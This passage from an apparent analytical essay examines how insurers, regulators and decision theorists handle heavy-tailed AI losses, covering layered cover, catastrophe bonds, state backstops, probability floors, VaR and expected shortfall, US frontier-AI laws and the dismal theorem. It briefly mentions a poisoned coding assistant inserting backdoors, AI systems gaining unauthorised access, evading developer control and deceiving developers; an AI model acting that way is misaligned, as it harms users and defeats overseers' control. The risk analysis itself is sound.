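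Cirillo and Taleb tested their method on 1,000 simulated losses between 100 and 100 million with α = 0.8. The true mean was 5,940, the sample average was 3,516, and their method gave 5,922. Some of that accuracy was luck, because two errors nearly cancelled out. The method assumes a smooth ceiling on losses but the simulation used an abrupt one, so with the correct α the formula gives about 6,880, which is 16% too high. Their estimate of α was slightly too high, at 0.82, which lowered the result. Even 6,880 is much closer to the true mean than the sample average was.

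Cirillo and Taleb also applied the method to Moscadelli's bank data, with the maximum loss H set at 100 billion. Halving H reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of cases by 13% for corporate finance, where the fitted tail has an infinite mean, but by only 2% for asset management, where α is about 1.2. They conclude that errors in H matter little as long as its order of magnitude is right. That is easy to get right for a bank, whose value anyone can look up, but people disagree about the order of magnitude of the largest loss AI could cause to society.

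### Ceilings written into contracts

Insurers can write a ceiling on their losses into the policy instead of estimating one. Leung and colleagues list a bounded maximum loss among six conditions that make a risk insurable. A policy limit meets that condition even if the underlying loss has no known maximum.

For large risks, insurers often sell cover in *layers*. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay the part of any loss between $10 billion and $20 billion. In the running example, the expected payment per event is

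∫ x^(−0.8) dx, from 10 to 20, = 5 · (20^0.2 − 10^0.2) = $1.18 billion.

With a 5% annual chance of an event, this comes to about $59 million a year. The insurer would start from this finite figure and charge more to cover its expenses and the risk it takes.

The layer's expected cost is also much less sensitive to the tail index than the mean of the whole loss. As α rises from 0.52 to 1.18, the bounds of the earlier 95% interval, the layer's expected cost falls from $124 million a year to $22 million, a factor of about six. The mean of the whole loss, with a ceiling of $100 trillion, falls by a factor of almost 90. An insurer can therefore sell a layer while knowing very little about the tail above it.

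A limit on each policy isn't enough to contain an insurer's losses if one failure causes thousands of claims. Gen Re, a reinsurer, gave a hypothetical example in August 2026. An insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a limit of $2 million, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. In an ordinary year, it expects 200 separate claims averaging $250,000, or $50 million in total. But 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant. If someone poisons the assistant's model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor, all 4,000 could claim at once, and the insurer could owe $8 billion.

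Nobody has the records to estimate how likely this is, so Gen Re proposes changing the contract. With a *sub-limit* of $100,000 per policy for losses that spread through shared software, the insurer owes at most $400 million, or 267% of its yearly premiums. Adding the ordinary $50 million brings the total to 300%, about where many reinsurance contracts stop paying. An insurer that doesn't know which customers share a supplier can still calculate a ceiling of $1 billion by multiplying the sub-limit by all 10,000 policies.

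This approach is attractive because it doesn't require a probability, but the ceiling is only enough to work out whether the insurer could survive the event. To judge whether the premium is high enough, someone still has to guess how likely the event is. A 1 in 100 chance each year adds at most $4 million to expected annual claims, while a 1 in 10 chance adds at most $40 million.

Capped losses can also add up for a reinsurer. Taleb and Cirillo note that it may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, each of which raises its maximum loss. A reinsurer that took half the losses of 40 insurers like Gen Re's could still lose $8 billion.

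### Exclusions, catastrophe bonds and state backstops

An insurer that excludes a risk caps its payout for that risk at zero. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 American insurers have filed to exclude AI from business policies, and state regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if a lawyer merely mentions AI in a complaint. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

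An insurer that files for an exclusion may not use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Most insurers haven't taken a position, according to a study by the research organisation RAND described in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). Their AI losses are then capped only by whatever general limit the policy has.

Insurers sell specialised AI cover, but CSIS found that they cap it at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover. Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

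Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect such worries to prove exaggerated. Existing policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and cyber insurance also started small and grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about ordinary claims, but in the running example, an event that costs more than $16.6 billion happens about once in 190 years, so a market of that size would still need limits.

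*Catastrophe bonds* are another source of money for large losses. Investors put up a sum that they lose if a specified disaster happens, and collect high interest if it doesn't. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them too. It assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average and would want a further four to six times that, or 8% to 12%, as compensation for the uncertainty. The developers would then pay 10% to 14% a year in total. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the bonds would provide about $350 million to $500 million.

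The 2% is an assumption. In the running example, a bond that paid out in full whenever an event cost more than $3.1 billion would have an expected loss of 2% a year. Half of those events would cost more than $7.5 billion, and $500 million would cover less than a fifteenth of the loss from any of these.

The bonds also need a definition of the disaster that triggers a payout. Basing the payout on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. Basing it on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above some threshold, would be faster, but the event might not reflect the damage well. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk is higher than developers assume. That inference is weak, since buyers might stay away because they can't estimate the risk, or because a disaster that triggered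 the bonds would probably make their AI shares crash too.

For the largest losses, CSIS proposes a state backstop modelled on the one that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created for American nuclear power. Each developer would have its own cover, the industry would fund a second layer, and the government would pay for losses above both. CSIS takes its figures from Trout and colleagues, who suggest about $500 million for the first layer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

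In the running example, with a ceiling of $100 trillion and industry money up to $20 billion, the average yearly payment would be $25 million from the first layer, about $230 million from the pool and about $2 billion from the government. The government's share is 89% of the expected loss, although it would pay nothing in 219 years out of 220. A government takes on most of the expected loss as soon as it gives the guarantee, even if the backstop is never triggered and so, as CSIS argues, ends up costing nothing.

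### Who pays above the ceiling

Capping what one party pays under a contract doesn't reduce the total damage. If an event costs $100 billion and the layers above pay in full, private cover provides $0.5 billion, the industry pool $19.5 billion and taxpayers $80 billion. Without the taxpayer backstop, the victims bear most of that $80 billion. A cost-benefit analysis for society has to include the full $100 billion, so an insurance policy's limit doesn't justify leaving larger losses out of the analysis.

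The same applies to limits between companies. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap most of its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $2 million because of a fault can recover at most $200,000. Some contracts instead shift losses to the AI company. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse others with no upper limit.

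Even without a contract, bankruptcy limits what a company pays. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this limit and the prospect of a government bailout among the reasons companies take too little care. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and faces the risk in the running example alone. Its own expected loss is 5% of (5·50^0.2 − 4) billion dollars, or about $350 million a year. If total losses are capped at $100 trillion, society's expected loss is $2.3 billion a year. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore spend at most about 15% of what preventing the event is worth to society.

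Extinction is the extreme case. Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue, so nobody would pay. Insurers and developers therefore have no financial reason to include extinction in their calculations, however likely it is.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The other kind of truncation ignores improbable payoffs instead of capping large ones. In his *Essai d'arithmétique morale* of 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. Mortality tables gave a man of 56 roughly that chance of dying within a day, and Buffon argued that such a man doesn't worry about it. In the St. Petersburg game, Buffon's rule leaves only the prizes for the first 13 flips, because the chance of needing exactly 13 flips is 1 in 8,192 and the chance of needing exactly 14 is 1 in 16,384. Each of the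 13 prizes adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the game is worth $13.

Two philosophers have revived the idea of ignoring very small probabilities. Nicholas Smith argued in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that choosing is a practical activity, like carpentry, and that no practical activity demands infinite precision, so every decision has some probability small enough to ignore. Bradley Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we only live once. Someone who gives up a lot for a minuscule chance of an enormous prize will almost certainly get nothing in return, and can't repeat the gamble often enough for the average to matter. Monton lets people choose the probability below which they ignore outcomes, and sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

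### Objections to a floor

The most technical objection is that the result depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. If the analyst in the running example groups yearly losses into bands $1 billion wide, Buffon's floor leaves out everything above about $28 billion, because each band above that has a probability below 1 in 10,000. With bands $10 billion wide, it leaves out everything above about $100 billion. With bands $1 wide, it leaves out every loss.

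Defenders can avoid this by ranking outcomes from best to worst and applying the floor to the end of the ranking. The analyst finds the loss that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in a year, $2.4 trillion, and counts any larger loss as $2.4 trillion, so the probability floor acts as a cap on losses. The expected loss is about $1 billion a year with Buffon's floor, $3.5 billion with a floor of one in a million, and $790 billion with Monton's. Monton's floor allows losses of up to $300 trillion trillion, so an analyst who adopts it would still need a separate cap.

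These results also show how much an estimate can depend on an arbitrary floor, since a risk counts in full if its probability is just above the floor and is ignored if it is just below. The $50 trillion collapse in the earlier catalogue adds about $5 billion a year to the expected loss if its yearly chance is 1 in 9,999, but an analyst who dropped outcomes rarer than 1 in 10,000 would ignore it at 1 in 10,001. Smith and Monton can fairly reply that many sensible rules have vague boundaries, such as the one between reckless and careful driving. But vague boundaries do little harm when the cases near them barely differ in importance, and here a small shift in the probability or the floor can change the estimate by billions of dollars.

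Small risks can also add up. Suppose a developer releases 10,000 software updates a year, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a serious failure. Someone who applies Buffon's floor to each update ignores all of them, although the chance of at least one failure during the year is 39%. Applying the floor to the year's updates together avoids this, but someone must then decide which risks to group, and grouping them by developer can still miss the total. If 10,000 developers each release one such update, each could ignore its own risk while the public faces the same 39% chance of at least one failure.

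Petra Kosonen raised a related problem in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024). Suppose a company has a 1 in 10 chance of getting approval for a product that, once approved, has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is 1 in 50,000, so under Buffon's floor the company would give up its catastrophe insurance for a token payment. If the product is approved, the chance rises to 1 in 5,000 and the company wants the insurance back, even though it knew all along that approval was possible. Kosonen shows that someone can exploit such reversals through a series of trades that are certain to leave a person who applies the floor worse off. That person can avoid the loss by making a plan in advance and sticking to it, but then has to make a choice that the floor rules out when the time comes.

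In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that the alternatives have serious problems too. They imagine someone who is certain to live one more year and can swap that for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the number of years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each swap looks good. But after 50,000 swaps, the person has about a 1 in 5 sextillion chance of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once.

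Someone who maximises expected years of life accepts every swap, while someone with Buffon's floor accepts the first 9,205 and refuses the next, even though it offers ten times as many years for almost the same chance. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must either be reckless like the first person or timid like the second, or else deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Bounded utility, which limits how much an outcome can matter, is also timid. So an odd refusal at the floor isn't enough reason to reject the rule. But Buffon's floor doesn't remove much of the recklessness, since by the 9,205th swap the person has already traded a guaranteed year of life for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a much longer one.

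### Applying a floor to AI extinction risk

Most published expert estimates of the chance of AI extinction are far too high to be dropped under a rule that ignores tiny probabilities. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer to their main question on extinction risk was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%, which is 38 times Buffon's floor of 0.01%. All these estimates could be badly wrong.

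Whether a probability falls below the floor depends on the period it covers. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below Buffon's floor. The experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is above it. An analyst who accepted the lower estimate and applied the floor to each year separately would ignore extinction every year until the end of the century.

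A probability floor is harder to apply to a single project. Suppose a small research project would lower the chance of extinction by 2100 by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that prevents eight deaths on average. Whether those deaths count depends on which probability the analyst compares with the floor. If it is the chance of extinction, the project lowers it from 3% to 2.9999999%. Both figures are far above any proposed floor, so the eight deaths count in full. If it is the chance that this project makes the difference, one in a billion is below Buffon's floor, which makes the project worthless, but above Monton's.

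Both versions have uncomfortable implications. Under the first, someone who thinks the total risk is 1 in 20,000 would give no value to a project that eliminated it and prevented 400,000 deaths on average, while someone who thinks the risk is 3% would value the project that prevents eight deaths on average. Under the second, a million such projects would each have no value, even though together they would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and prevent eight million deaths on average.

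The one-in-a-billion project might raise the risk instead of lowering it, which is a better reason to be wary of it than its falling below a probability floor. Safety research sometimes backfires, for instance by making a dangerous system easier to sell, and nobody can measure an effect this small. If the project is 51% likely to lower the risk by one in a billion and 49% likely to raise it by the same amount, the expected number of deaths it prevents falls from eight to 0.16.

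## Quantile measures and loss thresholds

Capping losses or dropping small probabilities changes the distribution so that its mean is finite. Banks and insurers often keep the distribution unchanged and use a *quantile*, an amount that losses exceed only with some chosen probability. Quantiles are finite however heavy the tail is, which makes them appealing when the mean is infinite. But regulators use them mainly to decide how much capital a company needs, which is a different question from how much harm a technology might do.

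### Measures that stay finite and measures that don't

*Value-at-Risk* (VaR) at level p is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a probability p of not exceeding. In the running example, a year's loss exceeds x billion dollars with probability 0.05·x^(−0.8), for x of at least 1. Setting this equal to 1 − p gives, for levels above 95%,

VaR = (0.05/(1 − p))^1.25 billion dollars.

VaR is zero at the 90% level because 95% of years have no event. It is $17.8 billion (10^1.25) at 99.5% and $133 billion (50^1.25) at 99.9%.

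Catastrophe modellers usually give the *return period*, 1/(1 − p) years, instead of the level p. The 99.5% VaR is then the "200-year loss". The chance of exceeding it at least once in 50 years is 22%, though the name misleads people into thinking that such a loss is two centuries away. Insurers also speak of a *probable maximum loss*, which in catastrophe modelling usually means the loss at some agreed return period, such as 100 or 250 years. Losses can exceed it despite the name. In the running example, the 250-year loss is $23.5 billion, and half of the losses above that exceed $56 billion.

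*Expected shortfall* (ES) takes account of what lies beyond the quantile. It is the average of VaR over all levels from p to 1:

ES = 1/(1 − p) · ∫ VaR(u) du, from p to 1.

For a Pareto tail with α above 1, expected shortfall (ES) is α/(α − 1) times value at risk (VaR), so it is twice VaR at α = 2 and six times VaR at α = 1.2. When α is 1 or less, the integral that defines ES diverges, and ES is infinite at every confidence level.

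*Range Value-at-Risk* averages VaR only up to a second level q below 1, so it is finite too. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo introduced it in 2010 because a few extreme data points can change an estimate of ES drastically. Chen and Wang list it with VaR among the measures that remain useful when the mean is infinite.

| Measure of the yearly loss | Running example (α = 0.8) | Same event rate, α = 1.2 |
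|---|---|---|
| 90% VaR | 0 | 0 |
| 99% VaR (100-year loss) | $7.5bn | $3.8bn |
| 99.5% VaR (200-year loss) | $17.8bn | $6.8bn |
| 99.9% VaR (1,000-year loss) | $133bn | $26bn |
| Range VaR from 99.5% to 99.9% | $44bn | $12bn |
| 99.5% ES | infinite | $41bn |

Range VaR depends heavily on the upper level, where the averaging stops. In the running example, it is $44 billion with an upper level of 99.9%, $120 billion at 99.99%, and $266 billion at 99.999%. The upper level works much like the probability floors in the previous section and is just as hard to justify.

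A ceiling on losses makes expected shortfall (ES) finite, but the ceiling then largely determines its value. The 99.5% ES is $429 billion with a ceiling of $100 trillion and about $1.2 trillion with a ceiling of $10,000 trillion. The 99.5% value at risk (VaR) is $17.8 billion in both cases.

### Why convex measures fail

ES belongs to a large family called *convex risk measures*. If ρ is such a measure, then for any two losses X and Y,

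ρ(½X + ½Y) ≤ ½ρ(X) + ½ρ(Y),

and the same goes for any other weights. In other words, mixing two losses never counts as riskier than the average of the two. This is an attractive property for a regulator who wants to reward diversification, but Chen and Wang note that every convex risk measure is infinite for losses with an infinite mean.

No convex risk measure can assign a finite value to a loss with an infinite mean, at least if the measure depends only on the loss's distribution. By convexity, the average of many independent copies of the loss can't count as riskier than a single copy. But because the mean is infinite, the average of enough copies is almost certain to exceed $1 trillion, so its measured risk must be at least about $1 trillion. The measured risk of the single loss must then be at least that high. The same reasoning works for any larger amount, so no finite value is high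 enough.

VaR can be finite for losses with an infinite mean because it isn't convex, but it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond the quantile are. A loss that never exceeds $18 billion can have the same 99.5% VaR as the running example. Adding up separate VaRs can also understate the risk of a group, since pooling independent infinite-mean losses makes large totals more likely. For n independent losses with the same Pareto tail, the VaR of the total at very high levels is about n^(1/α − 1) times the sum of the separate VaRs. With eight losses and α = 0.8, that is 1.68 times, so someone who added up the eight figures would set aside about 40% too little.

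### Bank capital as a test case

Banks tried to use VaR for losses of this kind. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, a bank could calculate its own capital requirement for operational losses if its model met a standard comparable to a 99.9% VaR over one year. In the most common method, the *loss distribution approach*, the bank fitted one distribution to the number of losses per year and another to their sizes, simulated the total yearly loss, and took its 99.9% quantile.

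The rules generally required at least five years of a bank's own loss data, which banks supplemented with outside data and expert scenarios. Estimates of a 1,000-year loss were therefore mostly extrapolation. If a bank has 25 losses a year above $1 million, with a Pareto tail, its 99.9% VaR is about (25/0.001)^(1/α) million dollars, because a huge yearly total nearly always comes from one huge loss. That is about $5 billion at α = 1.2, $25 billion at α = 1, $314 billion at α = 0.8 and $1.9 trillion at α = 0.7, which is finite but more than any bank's capital. Moscadelli's estimates for banks' business lines covered this whole range of α.

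Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues warned in 2006 that extremely heavy-tailed data raised problems for this approach, including its treatment of diversification. Basel II required banks to add up the capital for each category of operational loss unless they could justify their own estimates of correlation. Adding gives no credit for diversification, but it still isn't cautious when the losses are independent and have infinite means, as the example of eight losses above shows.

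In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing banks' internal models for operational risk, and its final rules of December 2017 did so. It said that the models were too complex and that banks' modelling practices varied so widely that their capital figures weren't comparable, which had eroded confidence in them. The Committee did not cite infinite means, but one would expect wide variation when the 99.9% quantile changes by a factor of several hundred as α goes from 1.2 to 0.7.

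The replacement is a formula based mainly on a bank's income. It adjusts the result for the bank's average yearly operational losses over ten years. This brings back a sample average, but a logarithm limits its effect. If a bank's income implies $1 billion of capital and its past losses leave that figure unchanged, one extra loss of $10 billion would raise the requirement to about $2.4 billion. Countries can also leave past losses out of the calculation, as the European Union and the United Kingdom have chosen to do.

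European insurers are still subject to a quantile rule, the EU's Solvency II requirement since 2016 that they hold enough capital to cover a 99.5% VaR over one year. They can use their own models if supervisors approve. A 99.5% VaR requires less extrapolation than a 99.9% VaR. As α rises from 0.52 to 1.18, across the earlier 95% interval, the 99.5% VaR in the running example falls from $84 billion to $7 billion, a factor of 12. The 99.9% VaR falls from $1.85 trillion to $27 billion, a factor of 67, which is not much better than the factor of almost 90 for the mean with a ceiling of $100 trillion.

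Switzerland instead uses a 99% ES, which requires a finite mean. Chen and Wang point out that the Swiss regulator's default tail index for some aircraft insurance is exactly 1. At that index, ES is infinite unless a policy limit or some other ceiling bounds the loss.

All these rules are meant to keep a company solvent in all but the worst years. Stopping at a quantile is fairly reasonable for that purpose, since somebody else bears the losses beyond the point of bankruptcy. But a government that weighs the risks of AI for a whole country usually has to bear those losses itself.

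### Adding an extinction risk

Suppose the country in the running example has 340 million people and faces a separate event that would kill all of them. At $10 million a life, which is close to the figures US agencies use, the loss is $3,400 trillion. The table keeps the $100 trillion ceiling on ordinary AI losses so that the means can be compared.

| Yearly chance that everyone dies | Expected loss per year | 99.5% VaR |
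|---|---|---|
| None | $2.3 billion | $17.8 billion |
| 0.1% | $3.4 trillion | $23.5 billion |
| 0.2% | $6.8 trillion | $34 billion |
| 0.4% | $13.6 trillion | $133 billion |
| 0.49% | $16.7 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| 0.6% | $20.4 trillion | $3,400 trillion |
| 10% | $340 trillion | $3,400 trillion |

A 0.1% chance of extinction multiplies the expected loss by nearly 1,500 but raises VaR by only a third, because the extinction event takes up just 0.1 of the 0.5 percentage points beyond the quantile. Ordinary losses fill the other 0.4 points, so the new 99.5% VaR is the old 250-year loss of $23.5 billion. The size of the extinction event doesn't affect this calculation, so VaR would be the same if the event killed a thousand people and cost $10 billion more than the VaR.

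Once the chance passes 0.5%, VaR jumps to the full $3,400 trillion and stays there. An official who judged policies by VaR would see no benefit in cutting the chance from 10% to 0.6%, which would prevent an average of 32 million deaths a year, but would see a large benefit in cutting it from 0.6% to 0.49%, which would prevent about 370,000.

Changing the VaR level only changes how likely extinction must be before VaR jumps. With a 0.2% chance of extinction, the 99.5% VaR that insurers use is $34 billion, while the 99.9% VaR that banks used is $3,400 trillion, about 100,000 times as much. The period also matters, as it does with a probability floor. A yearly chance of 0.4% is below the insurers' 0.5% cutoff, but it adds up to 0.8% over two years, which is above the cutoff.

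The disagreement over AI extinction dominates the expected loss but has little effect on the 99.5% VaR. The 2022 forecasts described earlier imply annual extinction probabilities of about 1 in 20,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 2,600 for AI experts. Adding the first to the running example gives a 99.5% VaR of $18.0 billion, and adding the second gives $19.7 billion.

ES would do better here. With the ceiling on ordinary losses, a 0.1% chance of extinction raises the 99.5% ES from $429 billion to about $680 trillion. Extinction alone gives no reason to abandon ES for VaR, because the death toll in one country is bounded. The reason to switch comes from the ordinary losses, but an analyst who switches to deal with them also loses sight of extinction.

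### Loss thresholds in AI law

American state laws on AI also use loss amounts, but in definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

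New York originally set its threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) uses California's figures instead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with its own law on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical, but Illinois is the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

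The definition triggers duties for developers. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks for each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A cutoff is enough for this purpose, because nobody has to estimate a tail index to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

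The cutoff also makes different kinds of harm comparable, though only at one point. Equating 50 casualties with $1 billion in damage implies $20 million per casualty, and New York's original figures implied $10 million. These are hardly careful valuations, since a serious injury counts as much as a death. The casualty and damage tests are separate, so an incident with 49 deaths and $900 million in damage would meet neither.

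Whether a loss meets the definition depends on its cause as well as its size. All six events in the earlier catalogue cost more than $1 billion, but only the ransomware and the attack on power grids resemble anything on the states' lists. A three-day outage or a simultaneous failure of payment agents involves no weapon, crime or escape from control, so it could cause a $100 billion loss and still fall outside the definition.

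The definition treats all losses above the legal threshold alike. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. One halves a 1 in 20 yearly chance of a $2 billion theft by an AI agent. The other removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people. If the developer counts only the chance of crossing the threshold, the safeguard against theft is 25 times as good, because it lowers that chance by 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.1. But at $10 million a life, the safeguard against the pandemic prevents 2,000 times as much expected loss, $100 billion a year compared with $50 million.

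SB 53 doesn't direct developers to reason this way. Its findings call for care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks, and it allows several tiers of threshold, but it leaves developers to decide how much worse one catastrophe is than another. The penalties don't rank catastrophes by severity either. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, for failures such as not reporting an incident or not following its own framework, regardless of the damage.

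SB 53's reporting duties could eventually ease the shortage of data on AI losses. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for future policy. Besides billion-dollar disasters, the critical safety incidents that developers must report include any death or injury from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Billion-dollar disasters alone would take centuries to provide enough data for a Hill estimate. However, California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it arose from internal use. Adding an estimate of the loss in dollars and casualties would make the reports far more useful for estimating a tail.

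California may soon go beyond disclosure. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a cap on AI systems improving themselves, and emergency powers to shut AI down (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). An official deciding whether to shut a system down would have to judge how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and a threshold of 50 casualties would be of little help in making that judgment.

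### Numerical risk tolerances

Regulators of other dangerous industries also limit the probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a *risk threshold*. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has also proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at an industrial site as intolerable if its yearly probability exceeds 1 in 5,000. The American AI laws use nearly the same death toll but don't specify a probability.

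AI developers have mostly defined their limits by what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a zero on whether it stated its risk tolerance as a quantified probability and severity. The framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the states' figures, but attached no probability to any specific risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often don't fit established risk management, where safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm.

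Koessler and colleagues think companies should set risk thresholds, use them to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and estimates of AI risk are very unreliable anyway.

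Heavy tails make this unreliability worse. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing more than $100 billion. In the running example the chance is about 1 in 800, so the AI system doesn't meet the standard. But over the earlier interval for α, from 0.52 to 1.18, the chance ranges from about 1 in 220 to 1 in 4,600, so 25 past losses aren't enough to tell whether the system meets it. The chance is still easier to estimate than the mean, because it is finite for every α.

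A tolerance with several levels can also rank harms. Koessler and colleagues observe that thresholds in other industries more often consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity than of a single pair. Together, the pairs set an upper limit on the exceedance curve. If the permitted probability falls a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in the loss, and a system meets the limit at every amount, its expected loss is finite. A regulator could write such a rule now, but showing that a system complies with it at $10 trillion would require knowledge of the tail that nobody has.

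### Choosing by a quantile

Some economists have proposed a general decision rule based on quantiles. The decision-maker picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and chooses the option whose payoff has the highest τ-quantile. Setting τ = 0.5 compares medians. A lower τ is more cautious, and τ = 0.005 amounts to minimising the 99.5% VaR. Charles Manski described the rule in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1988), and Marzena Rostek derived it from axioms about preferences in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010).

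One advantage of the rule is that it gives every option a finite value, so it can rank options whose expected values are all infinite. Another is that it needs only an ordering of outcomes from worst to best. In the example of the country, the decision-maker has to judge that everyone dying is worse than the ordinary AI losses, but doesn't need to put a value on each life or set a ceiling on losses. Much of the disagreement about how to value a catastrophe would then be irrelevant.

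The main objection is that the rule gives no weight to how good or bad the outcomes on either side of the quantile are. Suppose a new AI system would eliminate all the ordinary losses in the running example but create a 0.49% chance each year of killing all 340 million people. The 99.5% VaR would fall from $17.8 billion to zero, so someone following the rule with τ = 0.005 would adopt the system. On average, the system would kill about 1.7 million people a year and prevent losses of $2.3 billion.

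Someone who finds this unacceptable could choose a much smaller τ, such as one in a million. Then the 0.49% chance rules the system out. But if the country already faced a 10% chance of extinction, lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would not change the measure, because the one-in-a-million quantile would still be everyone's death. No choice of τ avoids both problems, because a single quantile treats a catastrophe as decisive if its probability exceeds τ and ignores it otherwise.

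## Risk aversion and Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists usually judge risky options by *expected utility*. Unlike a quantile, it weights how good or bad every outcome is by its probability. Utility also reflects that a dollar matters more to someone who has little. Expected utility can therefore be infinitely negative even if the possible loss in money is capped, because the value of one more dollar can rise without limit as consumption nears zero.

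The standard choice is *CRRA utility*, short for constant relative risk aversion. For consumption c, it is

U(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln c when γ = 1,

where γ measures risk aversion. The value of a little extra consumption, or *marginal utility*, is c^(−γ). With γ = 2, a fairly typical choice, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with 1% of it.

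Suppose the world consumes $100 trillion a year and the losses in the running example come out of that. With losses capped at that amount, the expected loss is $2.3 billion a year, or about 0.002% of consumption. But there is a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of losing everything. With γ = 2, utility is −1/c, which is minus infinity at c = 0, so expected utility is minus infinity too. Someone with this utility function would give up any share of consumption short of all of it to remove the risk.

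Even without the total losses, 1/c has an infinite mean. The chance that less than a small fraction ε of consumption survives is still proportional to ε, so 1/c has a tail index of 1. More generally, if 1/c has tail index α, then marginal utility, (1/c)^γ, has tail index α/γ, and its expected value is infinite when γ is at least α. For γ above 1, expected utility is negative infinity when γ is at least α + 1.

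### How an unknown spread makes a price infinite

Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that ordinary statistical learning can produce this kind of infinity. His result, which he called the *dismal theorem*, concerns how much consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption.

Set today's consumption to 1, call consumption in about two centuries C, and let Y = ln C. If β is the weight people give to future utility, the price is

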